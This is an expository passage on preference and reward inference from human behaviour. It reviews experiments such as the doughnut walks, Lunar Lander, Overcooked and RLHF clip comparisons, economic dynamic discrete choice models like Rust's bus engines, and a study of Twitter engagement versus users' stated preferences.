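A programmer who writes a simulated person's reward function also decides what counts as a mistake. To simulate a short-sighted woman, she sets a discount factor of 0.9 for the woman's true interests and 0.4 for her planning. If the bakery is worth 2, the woman stops at the café, and an assistant that sends her on to the bakery scores well. If the programmer instead sets both factors to 0.4, the woman still stops at the café, but the same assistant scores badly because stopping was best for her. An experimenter who studies real people can't look up which pair of discount factors describes a participant.

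## Experiments with human participants

Researchers check inferences about real people's goals in two ways. Some assign the goal by having participants play for points. Others leave the goal unknown and test whether an algorithm draws the same conclusions from a participant's behaviour as other people do.

### Alice, Beth and the doughnuts

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, compared an algorithm with human judges. They drew short walks on a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one, Alice sets out along the shortest way to the café but goes into the second doughnut shop when she reaches it. A perfect planner would not do this, because the first branch was nearer if she wanted a doughnut, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café.

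Hyperbolic discounting can explain Alice's walk. It divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 4 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth 10. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps away, the second is 4 and the café is 6. At the start, the café has the highest discounted value, 10/7 ≈ 1.43, compared with 4/4 = 1 for the nearer doughnut. But at the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth its full 4, while the café, two steps further on, is worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.3.

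Alice is a *naive* discounter, because she plans as if her later self will weigh things as she does now. Beth has the same tastes and the same k, but she is *sophisticated*: she foresees that she will change her mind. She knows that the short route will end in a doughnut, so she takes an 8-step detour that avoids the shop. At the start, the detour is worth 10/9 = 1.11 to her, still slightly more than the nearer doughnut.

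An analyst who sees only the walks has to infer Alice's and Beth's tastes and discounting together. If a doughnut is worth 4 and Alice makes no random errors, then with k = 1 the café must be worth more than 7 to her, or she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. It must also be worth less than 12, or she would have walked past the second doughnut shop. With k = 2 the range is about 7.4 to 20, and with k = 0 no value fits. Beth's detour is more informative, because with k = 1 the café must be worth between 9 and 12 to her. If it were worth more than 12, she could have trusted herself on the short route.

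Evans and colleagues describe a person by her utilities, her beliefs about the shops, her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), her discount rate k and the noise in her choices. The analyst applies Bayes' rule to these full descriptions, not just to reward functions. The probability that she prefers the café is the sum of the probabilities of all descriptions in which she does. This method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only because it considers a short list of possible planners, which excludes people who pursue the opposite of what they want.

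A false belief, rather than temptation, might explain Beth's choice. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it. Perhaps she took the long way round because she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The more confident she was that the shop was open, the more the walk suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the walk gives no evidence about whether she likes them.

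Evans and colleagues then showed the walks to people in three experiments.

- They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier walks in which she had chosen the café. The participants rated four explanations of the new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.
- Another 71 people (31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's) had no such background and wrote their own explanations. Most wrote about false beliefs or simple preferences, and fewer about temptation. The algorithm picked out the same three leading explanations as they did for each walk.
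- A further 50 people saw three walks by one person, two ending in doughnuts and one at the café. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants said that she did. A version of the algorithm without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

The last result is weaker than it looks. Evans and colleagues report 54% with a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. But if each of the 50 people answered once, 7 points is only one standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%. The 54% is also hard to compare with the algorithm's figure, because it is the share of participants who thought the café more likely, while the algorithm's figure is the probability it assigns to the café. If every participant had reasoned exactly as the algorithm does, each would have thought the café slightly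 more likely, and all 50 would have said so.

The first two experiments are evidence that people explain behaviour by temptation and ignorance, as the algorithm does, but not that either is right. Nobody took these walks, so there is no fact about what Alice wanted. With a real walker there might be such a fact, and the judges and the algorithm could both get it wrong, for instance if she went in because she saw a friend through the window.

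Whether human judgements are a good standard for testing an algorithm depends on what a preference is. If Armstrong is right that attributing preferences is a matter of interpretation, then human judgements are a natural source of the normative assumptions he wants, and an algorithm that matches those judgements has captured something useful. If a preference is a fact about a person's mind, then the judges are also only inferring it, using a human model of their own. Evans and colleagues assume that people infer preferences well in simple, familiar situations, and they list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

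### Playing by the wrong physics

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assigned 12 participants the goal of landing a craft between two flags in the game Lunar Lander. They attributed the participants' crashes to steering that would have been sensible if the game's physics had been different. Hong and colleagues' ten players later kept crashing in the same game.

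If the analyst knows the goal, he can turn inverse reinforcement learning around and infer the beliefs:

1. Have the person attempt several tasks whose reward functions are known. Here these were nine landing sites.
2. For each candidate version of the physics, work out how a nearly optimal player who believed in it would act. The candidates were 100 random settings of seven quantities, such as engine power and game speed.
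3. Find the mixture of candidates that makes the recorded actions most probable.

One landing site would not be enough to infer what a player believes the buttons do. A player who believed that every button led straight to the flags might press any of them, so that belief would explain any recording. With nine sites, the same belief about the buttons has to explain the flights to all nine.

The players' choices were best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did and had weaker forces. They seemed to underestimate gravity. Reddy and colleagues used this inferred belief to build an assistant that could help without knowing where the player wanted to land. Whenever the player pressed a button, the assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go next and fired whichever engine would actually take it there.

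Each participant played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. Participants succeeded much more often with the assistant (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001). Whether the assistant was present accounts for about 91% of the variation in success within participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" was 2.75 without the assistant and 5.25 with it.

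Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that they inferred the beliefs accurately, since nobody can observe those directly. But the result may have another explanation, because the assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. A player who understood the physics perfectly but pressed the keys slowly would benefit from that too, and her unassisted flights might also look like good play in a slower game. The experiment had no condition in which the game simply ran more slowly for everyone. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real physics but find it too demanding to plan with.

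The distinction hardly matters for helping someone land, but it might matter for inferring what she wants. Reddy and colleagues tested that inference only on simulated people using scrambled buttons on a 7-by-7 grid. Maximum-entropy inference failed when it assumed that these people knew what the buttons did, but recovered accurate rewards when it first learned their beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known goals. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time beat random guessing but did much worse than learning the beliefs first, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

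### Mistakes that last

A commuter can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but for four days running she takes A. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from this example and move the randomness. In their model a person draws a whole policy once and then keeps it:

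the probability of policy π is proportional to exp(β × the expected total reward of π)

Good policies are more common than bad ones, but someone who has a bad one goes on making the same mistakes.

A simplified version with two routes shows the difference. Suppose route B is better than route A by 1, and β = 1. The standard formula gives a 27% chance of A every day, regardless of earlier choices. Suppose instead that A is the usual route for 27% of people and B for the other 73%, and that everyone takes their usual route nine times in ten. After someone takes A four days in a row, the odds that A is their usual route are about 2,400 to 1, and the predicted chance that they take A on the fifth day is 90%.

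Computing the full distribution is hard because there are many possible policies. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a situation and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list represents one imaginary person with her own habits. They trained the network so that these people would score well while differing from one another as much as possible. They then trained a second network on thousands of these people's games to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

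They tested it on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games in the same kitchens, although it started with no data on human play and each game lasted under three minutes. It did this partly by detecting when a player made the same poor move every time they reached the same spot.

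Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour. That is too strong, because Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that the Boltzmann model can still identify a person's best action if she also takes that action most often. But that condition fails for lasting habits, so the warning is fair for people like the commuter.

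They leave reward inference with the new model to later work, but the commuter example suggests how the model would change the inference. Suppose the analyst knows that one of A and B is better by 1, but not which. With the usual formula, four days of A multiply the odds that A is better by 55, and each further day multiplies them by 2.7. With the habit model, four days multiply the odds by only 2.7, and further days of A can't raise them any more. Once he knows her habit, he learns nothing more about her tastes from watching her repeat it. To learn more, he needs to observe her in new situations, or observe other commuters who share her tastes but have formed their own habits.

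### Teaching or just walking

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning left open whether people teach a robot or simply act in front of it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer if the robot doesn't know. Suppose a robot needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and starts by giving both answers equal probability. It watches a woman who keeps to the pavement if the grass is forbidden. If the grass is allowed, she takes either route with equal probability when she is just walking, but always takes the grass when she is teaching. The robot sees her take the pavement. It then puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one third if it assumes she is just walking, and at zero if it assumes she is teaching.

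Their proof that the literal reading is safer takes three steps. It concerns any game in which person and robot share the same payoff.

1. A robot that expects teaching responds as well as possible to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as a literal robot.
2. A teacher chooses her actions to suit the literal robot, so with that robot she does at least as well as someone who is just acting.
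3. The literal robot responds as well as possible to someone who is just acting, so with her it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching.

Together, these comparisons imply that a literal robot paired with a person who teaches does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching paired with a person who doesn't teach. In both pairings, the robot is wrong about the person.

But the two pairings involve different people, and a designer chooses only the robot. These payoffs are consistent with the theorem:

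| | Robot assumes she just acts | Robot assumes she teaches |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches | 5 | 10 |
| She just acts | 4 | 3 |

In this example, taking a teacher literally lowers performance by 5, and mistaking an ordinary walker for a teacher lowers it by 1. The theorem guarantees that the literal robot has the better worst case (4 against 3), but not that wrongly assuming a literal human lowers performance less than wrongly assuming a teacher. A designer who thought that most people teach would reasonably choose the robot that assumes teaching.

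The human data support the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points and were paid two cents a point. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group played only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and then play a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as well. This group visited several safe colours and sometimes looped over them.

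Each robot had to pick the right reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when both were paired with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with perfectly pedagogic teachers, the robot that expected teaching did better.

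Real teachers evidently differ from the model of a teacher, even though Ho and colleagues had tuned it to the same data. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot built on the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains part of the gap, but the drop was too small to put the literal robot ahead, so people must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

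Then they gave the robot a better human model, one in which people mix teaching with ordinary walking. It predicted the participants' moves far better, and the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. Their example, retold with walkers, has nine walks:

- A lake lover takes two walks by the lake and one through the park.
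- People who like shops take two walks through the park and four down the high street.

The first model gets all of these frequencies right. The second wrongly predicts that shop lovers go through the park two times in three. Yet if the robot starts with even odds on each taste and sees a walk through the park, it stays at even odds with the first model, whereas with the second it concludes that the walker is twice as likely to be a shop lover as not, which is correct for these walks.

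The second model does better only because the robot's prior is also wrong. Six of the nine walks were by shop lovers, and a robot that knew this would get the right answer from the first model. The bad human model happens to offset the wrong prior, just as the café analyst's errors in γ and β cancelled. This is still a problem in practice, because researchers usually choose between human models by how well they predict and rarely know the right prior.

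### What people look at in a short clip

Many systems now learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person watches two short clips and says which she prefers. The standard human model is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the total reward inside each clip as its utility. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted that people judge clips this way. In one of their examples, a car in the first clip speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, a car scrapes the wall and escapes. Only the second clip contains damage, so the standard model predicts that a person is more likely to choose the first.

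They proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = the value of the first state − (the rewards in the clip + the value of the last state)

where the value of a state is the most that one could still earn from there. Suppose a van loses 1 for each move. In one clip it drives two squares towards its destination, and in the other it drives two squares away. Both clips total −2, so the standard model expects people to split evenly. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the van now has four more moves to make than it needed. With the same formula applied to regret, 98% of people should choose the first.

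To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Players earned $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the cost of each move by a dollar or so. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After dropping people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

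They also excluded participants who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, treating this preference as a sign of confusion or inattention. They were probably right, but a participant may have enjoyed seeing the van crash, so researchers who assign a goal still have to decide which choices count as mistakes.

| Human model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
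| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The loss is the average log loss on the answers, and the last column converts it back to a probability. The regret model has the lower loss, but neither model predicts these people's answers well, even when given the true reward function. A separate test supports the idea behind regret. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

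The choice of model also affected the rewards that Knox and colleagues inferred. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the standard model, and with 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the standard model's performance, and without that batch, that model led to worse driving than acting at random.

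The standard model has trouble partly because, in games with an end, it can't distinguish some rewards that call for different behaviour. If an analyst adds 2 to the reward for every move, the van gains 1 with each move instead of losing 1. The total rewards of two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the standard model predicts the same answers as before. But the van's best behaviour is now to drive around for ever without delivering anything. Regret depends on the best behaviour, so under the regret model the answers would differ between the two rewards.

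*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people choose by regret but the analyst assumes they choose by summed reward. He then learns each action's *advantage*, which is 0 for the best action and minus the amount lost for any other. For the walker who likes the lake, at γ = 0.9, he infers a reward of 0 for every step of route A and −4 for setting out on route B. This is her true reward after potential shaping. A small misunderstanding about how people compare clips can therefore give him a reward function that fails when γ changes, and he has no reason to suspect the problem.

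### Changing the person to fit the model

If people don't answer as the human model assumes, a researcher can improve the model or change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a machine on such comparisons.) They used the delivery game again and tried three ways of moving people's answers towards summed reward or regret.

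The researchers first displayed each clip's total reward or its regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. The summed-reward group had 39 people, the regret group had 43, and a control group that saw neither number had 42. Each group's answers fitted its intended model better than the control group's answers did (p < 0.01), and the researchers mostly inferred better reward functions from them. Nobody could display these numbers outside an experiment, because calculating them requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

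In the next experiment, people were trained to calculate one of the two quantities and answer by it, with ten people in each group and 50 pairs of clips per person. Both groups again moved towards the intended model (p < 0.01). This led to better reward functions for the regret group but comparatively poor ones for the summed-reward group, even though that group's answers now fitted the model better. Milli and Dragan's warning about prediction and inference seems to apply here too.

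The training only partly carried over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. People trained on summed reward still answered more in line with it than the control group did, but people trained on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game had tired the regret group. This failure to transfer is a practical problem because the regret model had produced the better reward functions.

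The easiest method was to reword the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one that hinted at the intended model. This shifted answers toward that model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

The small p-values warrant some caution because the tests compare individual answers, and in the training experiment each group's answers came from only ten people. If a person's errors persist from one answer to the next, as Laidlaw and Dragan found in Overcooked, then 50 answers from one person provide much less evidence than one answer from each of 50 people, and a couple of unusual participants could shift a whole group's results.

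A more basic objection is that training people to fit a model may distort what the researcher wants to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people use their reward function when they answer, not the function itself. This is plausible in the delivery game, because the participants had just learned a price list, and practice at adding up prices doesn't alter the prices. The researchers also checked whether the training had simply taught people the price list better, and concluded that it hadn't.

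A passenger who compares clips of two rides in a driverless car has no list of how much each event is worth. She may dislike one ride because it ends with the car speeding towards a wall. If a trainer has taught her to add up only what happens within each clip, she may learn to ignore where the car is heading when the clip ends. Her answers will then fit the summed-reward model very well, but the car won't learn from them that she dislikes speeding towards a wall.

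The reply is that no way of asking people for their preferences is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a machine would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. They also cite D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026), who treat preference modelling as a kind of survey design. On this view, the untrained passenger is also answering a question that somebody worded, using a rule she made up on the spot. The reply also holds that a clear rule the analyst knows is better than an unclear one he has to guess.

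That is a good argument for telling people what the question means, but a less convincing one for choosing the meaning that suits the algorithm. Training could improve the model's fit to the passenger's answers either by clearing up a confusion or by teaching her to keep quiet about the wall.

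## Choices recorded in daily life

Navigation apps, bus depots and social networks record what people do when no researcher has set them a goal or taught them how to answer. The records can cover millions of people and many years, but they don't contain anybody's true reward function. An analyst who infers a reward function from some of the records can check whether it predicts the rest, check whether it still predicts people's choices after a price or a road changes, or ask people whether they wanted what they chose.

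Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review travel research in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and grade the evidence. They take accurate predictions of trips held back from the training data to show only that a model works for similar travellers on the same roads. To judge whether the model has found what travellers want, they ask for a real intervention or data whose true parameters are known. They found little evidence from interventions or from using a model on a different road network.

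Economists have inferred preferences from such records since the 1980s. They call their method *dynamic discrete choice*.

### Harold Zurcher's engines

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it for about $8,000. Old engines cost more to run and may break down with passengers on board. From ten years of odometer readings and repair diaries, Rust tried to infer how much Zurcher thought an old engine cost him. Rust described this as the inverse of the usual problem in operations research, eleven years before Russell posed it for machine learning.

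The model has four parts:

- The state x is the number of miles since the last engine replacement.
- The choice is to keep the engine or replace it.
- The reward is −c(x) for keeping the engine and −RC − c(0) for replacing it. Here c is the monthly cost of running an engine with that mileage, and RC is the price of a replacement minus the scrap value of the old engine.
- Mileage then grows by a random amount, starting again from zero if he has replaced the engine.

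If mileage were all that mattered, Zurcher should replace every engine when it reached a certain number of miles. In fact he replaced some at 82,400 miles and others at up to 387,300. An economist could add a random error to his choices, but Rust thought this inconsistent, because the theory would say that Zurcher chooses optimally and the statistics would say that he randomly doesn't. He assumed instead that Zurcher knows something about each bus that the odometer doesn't show, such as a strange noise. This is a shock to the reward for each option, as in McFadden's random utility model, and Zurcher takes it into account when he chooses. With Gumbel shocks, the result is

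log [P(replace) / P(keep)] = c(x) − c(0) − RC + γ × [V(0) − V(x)]

where V(0) and V(x) are the values of going into the next month with a new engine and with the old one. The spread of the shocks sets the units. Suppose that at some mileage a new engine costs 10 units, saves 0.5 this month and makes the future better by 6.5. The log-odds are −3, so Zurcher replaces the engine about 5% of the time. His choices can't show how much a unit is worth in dollars, but his accounts can. A replacement cost $8,062 on average, so in this example a unit is about $806 and the saving this month is about $400.

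A computer searches for the parameters of c that make the recorded decisions most probable, and it has to solve for V again for each guess. In 1987, each guess took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

The same 5% would also fit a Zurcher who ignores the future (γ = 0) and thinks that a new engine saves him 7 units, or about $5,600, in a single month. If c can have any shape, an analyst can make this substitution at every mileage, and so can't infer γ from the records. Rust gave c a formula with a few unknown parameters, which makes it possible to compare discount factors. The comparison only weakly favoured a monthly γ of 0.9999 over γ = 0 (p = 0.053, or 0.078 after corrections to how the records were processed).

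The model also assumes that the shocks are drawn afresh each month and depend on the past only through the current mileage. Rust calls this a strong assumption. An engine that has given trouble since it was installed would violate it, because Zurcher would take the same trouble into account every month. The model also treats mileage as outside his control, although the company moved its older buses to quieter routes.

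### The value of a second road

Rawat and Rust show that this model predicts the same choices as Ziebart's causal entropy method. In both, the value of being in a state is

V(s) = σ × log [the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/σ) over every action a]

where σ is the spread of the shocks in one model and the weight on entropy in the other. Suppose a commuter has two roads to work, each with a Q of 5, and σ = 1. The formula gives her a value of 5.69. If one road closes, it falls to 5.

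Economists attribute the extra 0.69 to the shocks. The road that suits her better varies from day to day, and with both open she can take whichever is better that day. In the entropy model, 0.69 is her bonus for dividing her trips evenly between the roads. Rawat and Rust remark that it isn't clear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. If her switching is just noise, she loses nothing when the road closes. Her trips look the same under all three explanations, but a city council would need to know which is true before deciding whether to pay for repairs.

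Matějka and McKay (2015) derived the same choice formula by assuming that a person has to spend effort to find out which option is better. If so, a sign showing current travel times might help the commuter more than a second road would. Their model covers a single choice, and Rawat and Rust note that extending it to a sequence of choices would require keeping track of what the commuter has learned so far.

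### What economists fix in advance

To meet the conditions of Magnac and Thesmar's theorem, economists usually assume a value for γ and a Gumbel distribution for the shocks, and fix the reward of one action, the *anchor*, in every state. Rawat and Rust note that economists can instead write the reward as a formula with few parameters, as Rust did for Zurcher. They also tend to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen next match the true probabilities.

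Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied people who read novels online in instalments, some of which they had to pay for. A reader can stop at any point, and the model uses stopping as its anchor, with a reward fixed at zero. This is sensible if stopping is always worth about the same to her, but it may be worth more at midnight than at noon because she can then go to sleep. With the reward for stopping fixed at zero, the model would make her seem to enjoy the same chapter less at midnight, even if it fit her choices perfectly.

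Comparing policies in the environment where the analyst observed a person doesn't require an anchor, because any reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives the correct comparison. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) derive confidence intervals for such comparisons in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Flexible machine learning methods usually lack these intervals.

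One of their applications is predicting what a person will do when she loses some of her options, like a commuter whose road closes. Every reward function that fits her earlier choices gives the same prediction, because potential shaping changes the value of all her remaining options equally. The prediction still depends on the assumed shocks. As in the red bus/blue bus problem, independent Gumbel shocks at a simple fork imply that drivers from the closed road will spread over the other roads in proportion to existing traffic, even if one of those roads runs beside the closed one.

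### Frequent breakdowns or expensive ones

The engines of Madison's newest buses cost about 25% more to replace than those of its 1975 buses, but Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust concluded that the cost of running them must have risen faster with mileage. That follows if Zurcher was choosing optimally, but it leaves open what the cost consisted of. In the model, c is a sum:

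c(x) = normal running costs + (the chance of a breakdown) × (the cost of a breakdown)

The cost of a breakdown includes the goodwill that Zurcher thought the company would lose. Rust had no records of breakdowns or of monthly running costs, so he could estimate only the total of the two costs.

Suppose the breakdown term is $200 a month. Zurcher might think there is a 1% chance of a breakdown costing $20,000 or a 2% chance of one costing $10,000, and he would replace engines at the same mileage either way. Then the manufacturer announces that the true chance is 2%, and he believes it. If he had thought the chance was 1%, his expected cost doubles to $400 and he starts replacing engines earlier, but if he had already thought it was 2%, he changes nothing.

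Beliefs add far more unknowns than choices can determine. Rust divided mileage into 90 bands for his calculations, so Zurcher's policy consists of 90 probabilities of replacing an engine. Describing his beliefs about which band a bus will reach next month, for each current band and each choice, could take up to 90 × 2 × 89 = 16,020 numbers. An analyst who assumes rational expectations can estimate those numbers from the odometer readings, but can't test from the choices alone whether Zurcher believed them.

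Rawat and Rust point out that some newer methods still assume rational expectations, even though they never estimate transition probabilities. These methods work directly from records of which state followed which action, so they use what actually happened in place of what the person expected.

If the analyst knows the reward, he can infer the person's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that Rust wrote with Axel Anderson and other colleagues. The state is the score within a game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Suppose a player wins more points when she serves wide than when she serves down the middle, but uses both serves equally often. If the receiver would not adapt, she could win more games by serving wide more often. If she also cares only about winning, she must be misjudging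 how well her serves work. Anderson and colleagues argue that professionals do make such mistakes and that distorted beliefs explain them.

They also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. Although the reward is as clear here as it ever is outside a laboratory, the assumed reward could still be wrong. A player with a sore shoulder may avoid her best serve because it hurts, and one thinking of the whole match may save it for a more important game. The analyst would mistake either reason for a false belief.

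The economist Charles Manski has long argued for asking people what probabilities they assign to future events. If Zurcher had said that an engine with 200,000 miles had a 2% chance of breaking down next month, the $200 would imply that he put the cost of a breakdown at $10,000. The analyst would then have to assume that Zurcher reported the belief he acted on, but would no longer have to assume that the belief was true.

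### Predicting trips that the model has not seen

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues fitted their maximum-entropy method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. According to Rawat and Rust, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes not used in the fitting. Rawat and Rust give two reasons why a later study of taxis in Shanghai also did well. A driver who turns left is certain to end up on the street to the left, and the researchers only wanted to match the routes drivers took, not predict what drivers would do if something changed.

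The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Matt Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers weigh traffic and distance against factors such as hills, safety and scenery. Its recommended routes improved "global route quality" by 16 to 24%.

Quality here is the share of recorded trips that exactly follow the route the system would have suggested. The percentages are relative gains, so if an earlier method matched 50 trips in 100, a 16% improvement would raise that to 58.

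This is a good measure of how well the system predicts trips, and a large gain on so many of them is impressive. But it counts a driver's habits and mistakes as correct answers. If the system suggests a quieter road that she doesn't know but would love, the suggestion counts as a miss. If she takes a route only because the app recommended it, the match shows that she follows recommendations.

A reward function with so many parameters can also absorb facts unrelated to preferences. Tran and colleagues warn that these may include errors in the data and options that weren't really available. For example, if the map leaves out a locked gate, drivers avoid that road and the model gives it a low reward. The model's recommendations are then good only while the gate stays locked.

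### When conditions change

Predicting how people respond to a change in prices is a harder test. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which economists estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment, then correctly predicted how the experiment changed the treated group's behaviour. One was the study of online novels. The other, by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006), concerned a programme in Mexico that paid families to keep their children in school. Families outside the programme already gave up different amounts of a child's wages by keeping the child in school, so the model could treat the payment as a reduction in that loss.

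A model that only copied past behaviour would have had no payments to learn from, so this is evidence that the estimated trade-off between money and schooling carries over to new conditions. It is weaker evidence about what the families wanted. Suppose parents underestimate how much school will raise their children's earnings, both before and after the payments begin. A model that assumes their beliefs are correct will underestimate how much they care about their children's future. It may still predict enrolment accurately, because the parents' mistake has not changed. Exposing the model's error would require changing what parents believe, for instance by telling them what local graduates earn.

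Economists also use these models to compare untried policies. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danes want from their cars, and calculated that lowering the tax on new cars while raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. If Denmark made the change, its records could be used to check the predictions about revenue and emissions, but not the prediction that most citizens would be better off, because the researchers measured that benefit using the inferred reward function.

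### What people click on and what they say they want

Social networks rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, such as whether a user would reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. This ranking treats a response as a sign that the user wants to see the tweet.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 806 Americans, recruited in February 2023, who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets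 like it.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
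| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses the tweets. If time spent measures preference, users prefer the algorithm's selection. When asked, however, they say they prefer it only very slightly overall, and they like its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. The design rules out the simple explanation that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts, since both sets of tweets reflect whom they follow.

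Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline. This only partly supports the hope that people say they want kinder content than they click on.

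Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users didn't see more tweets from their own side. That result comes partly from the researchers' own preference, which they applied to tweets that users had rated equally.

The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and each timeline came from a pool of only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked. People may also consider how their answers will look when a survey asks about their reading habits. The audit shows that two kinds of evidence about the same people disagree, but not which kind is right.

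Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model how such a disagreement could arise. Each user has an impulsive self, which keeps scrolling whenever the next post is tempting enough, and a reflective self, which compares the post with other uses of the time. Suppose the time spent on each post is worth 2 elsewhere, and a woman's reflective self values the first post at 5, the second at 3 and every later one at 1. She would do best to stop after two posts, for a net gain of 4. If her impulsive self carries on to the tenth, she loses 1 on each of the eight extra posts and ends up 4 worse off than if she had never opened the app.

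Now suppose the later posts are better, and each is worth 3. She reads ten again but gains 12. The platform records ten posts in both cases. If it changes the feed and she reads more, that alone doesn't show whether the new feed serves her better or just tempts her more.

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so that decision may be better evidence than the scrolling. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system built on this idea, which learns from when users come back. The system assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones to serve, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Most people would probably accept it, at least for scrolling.

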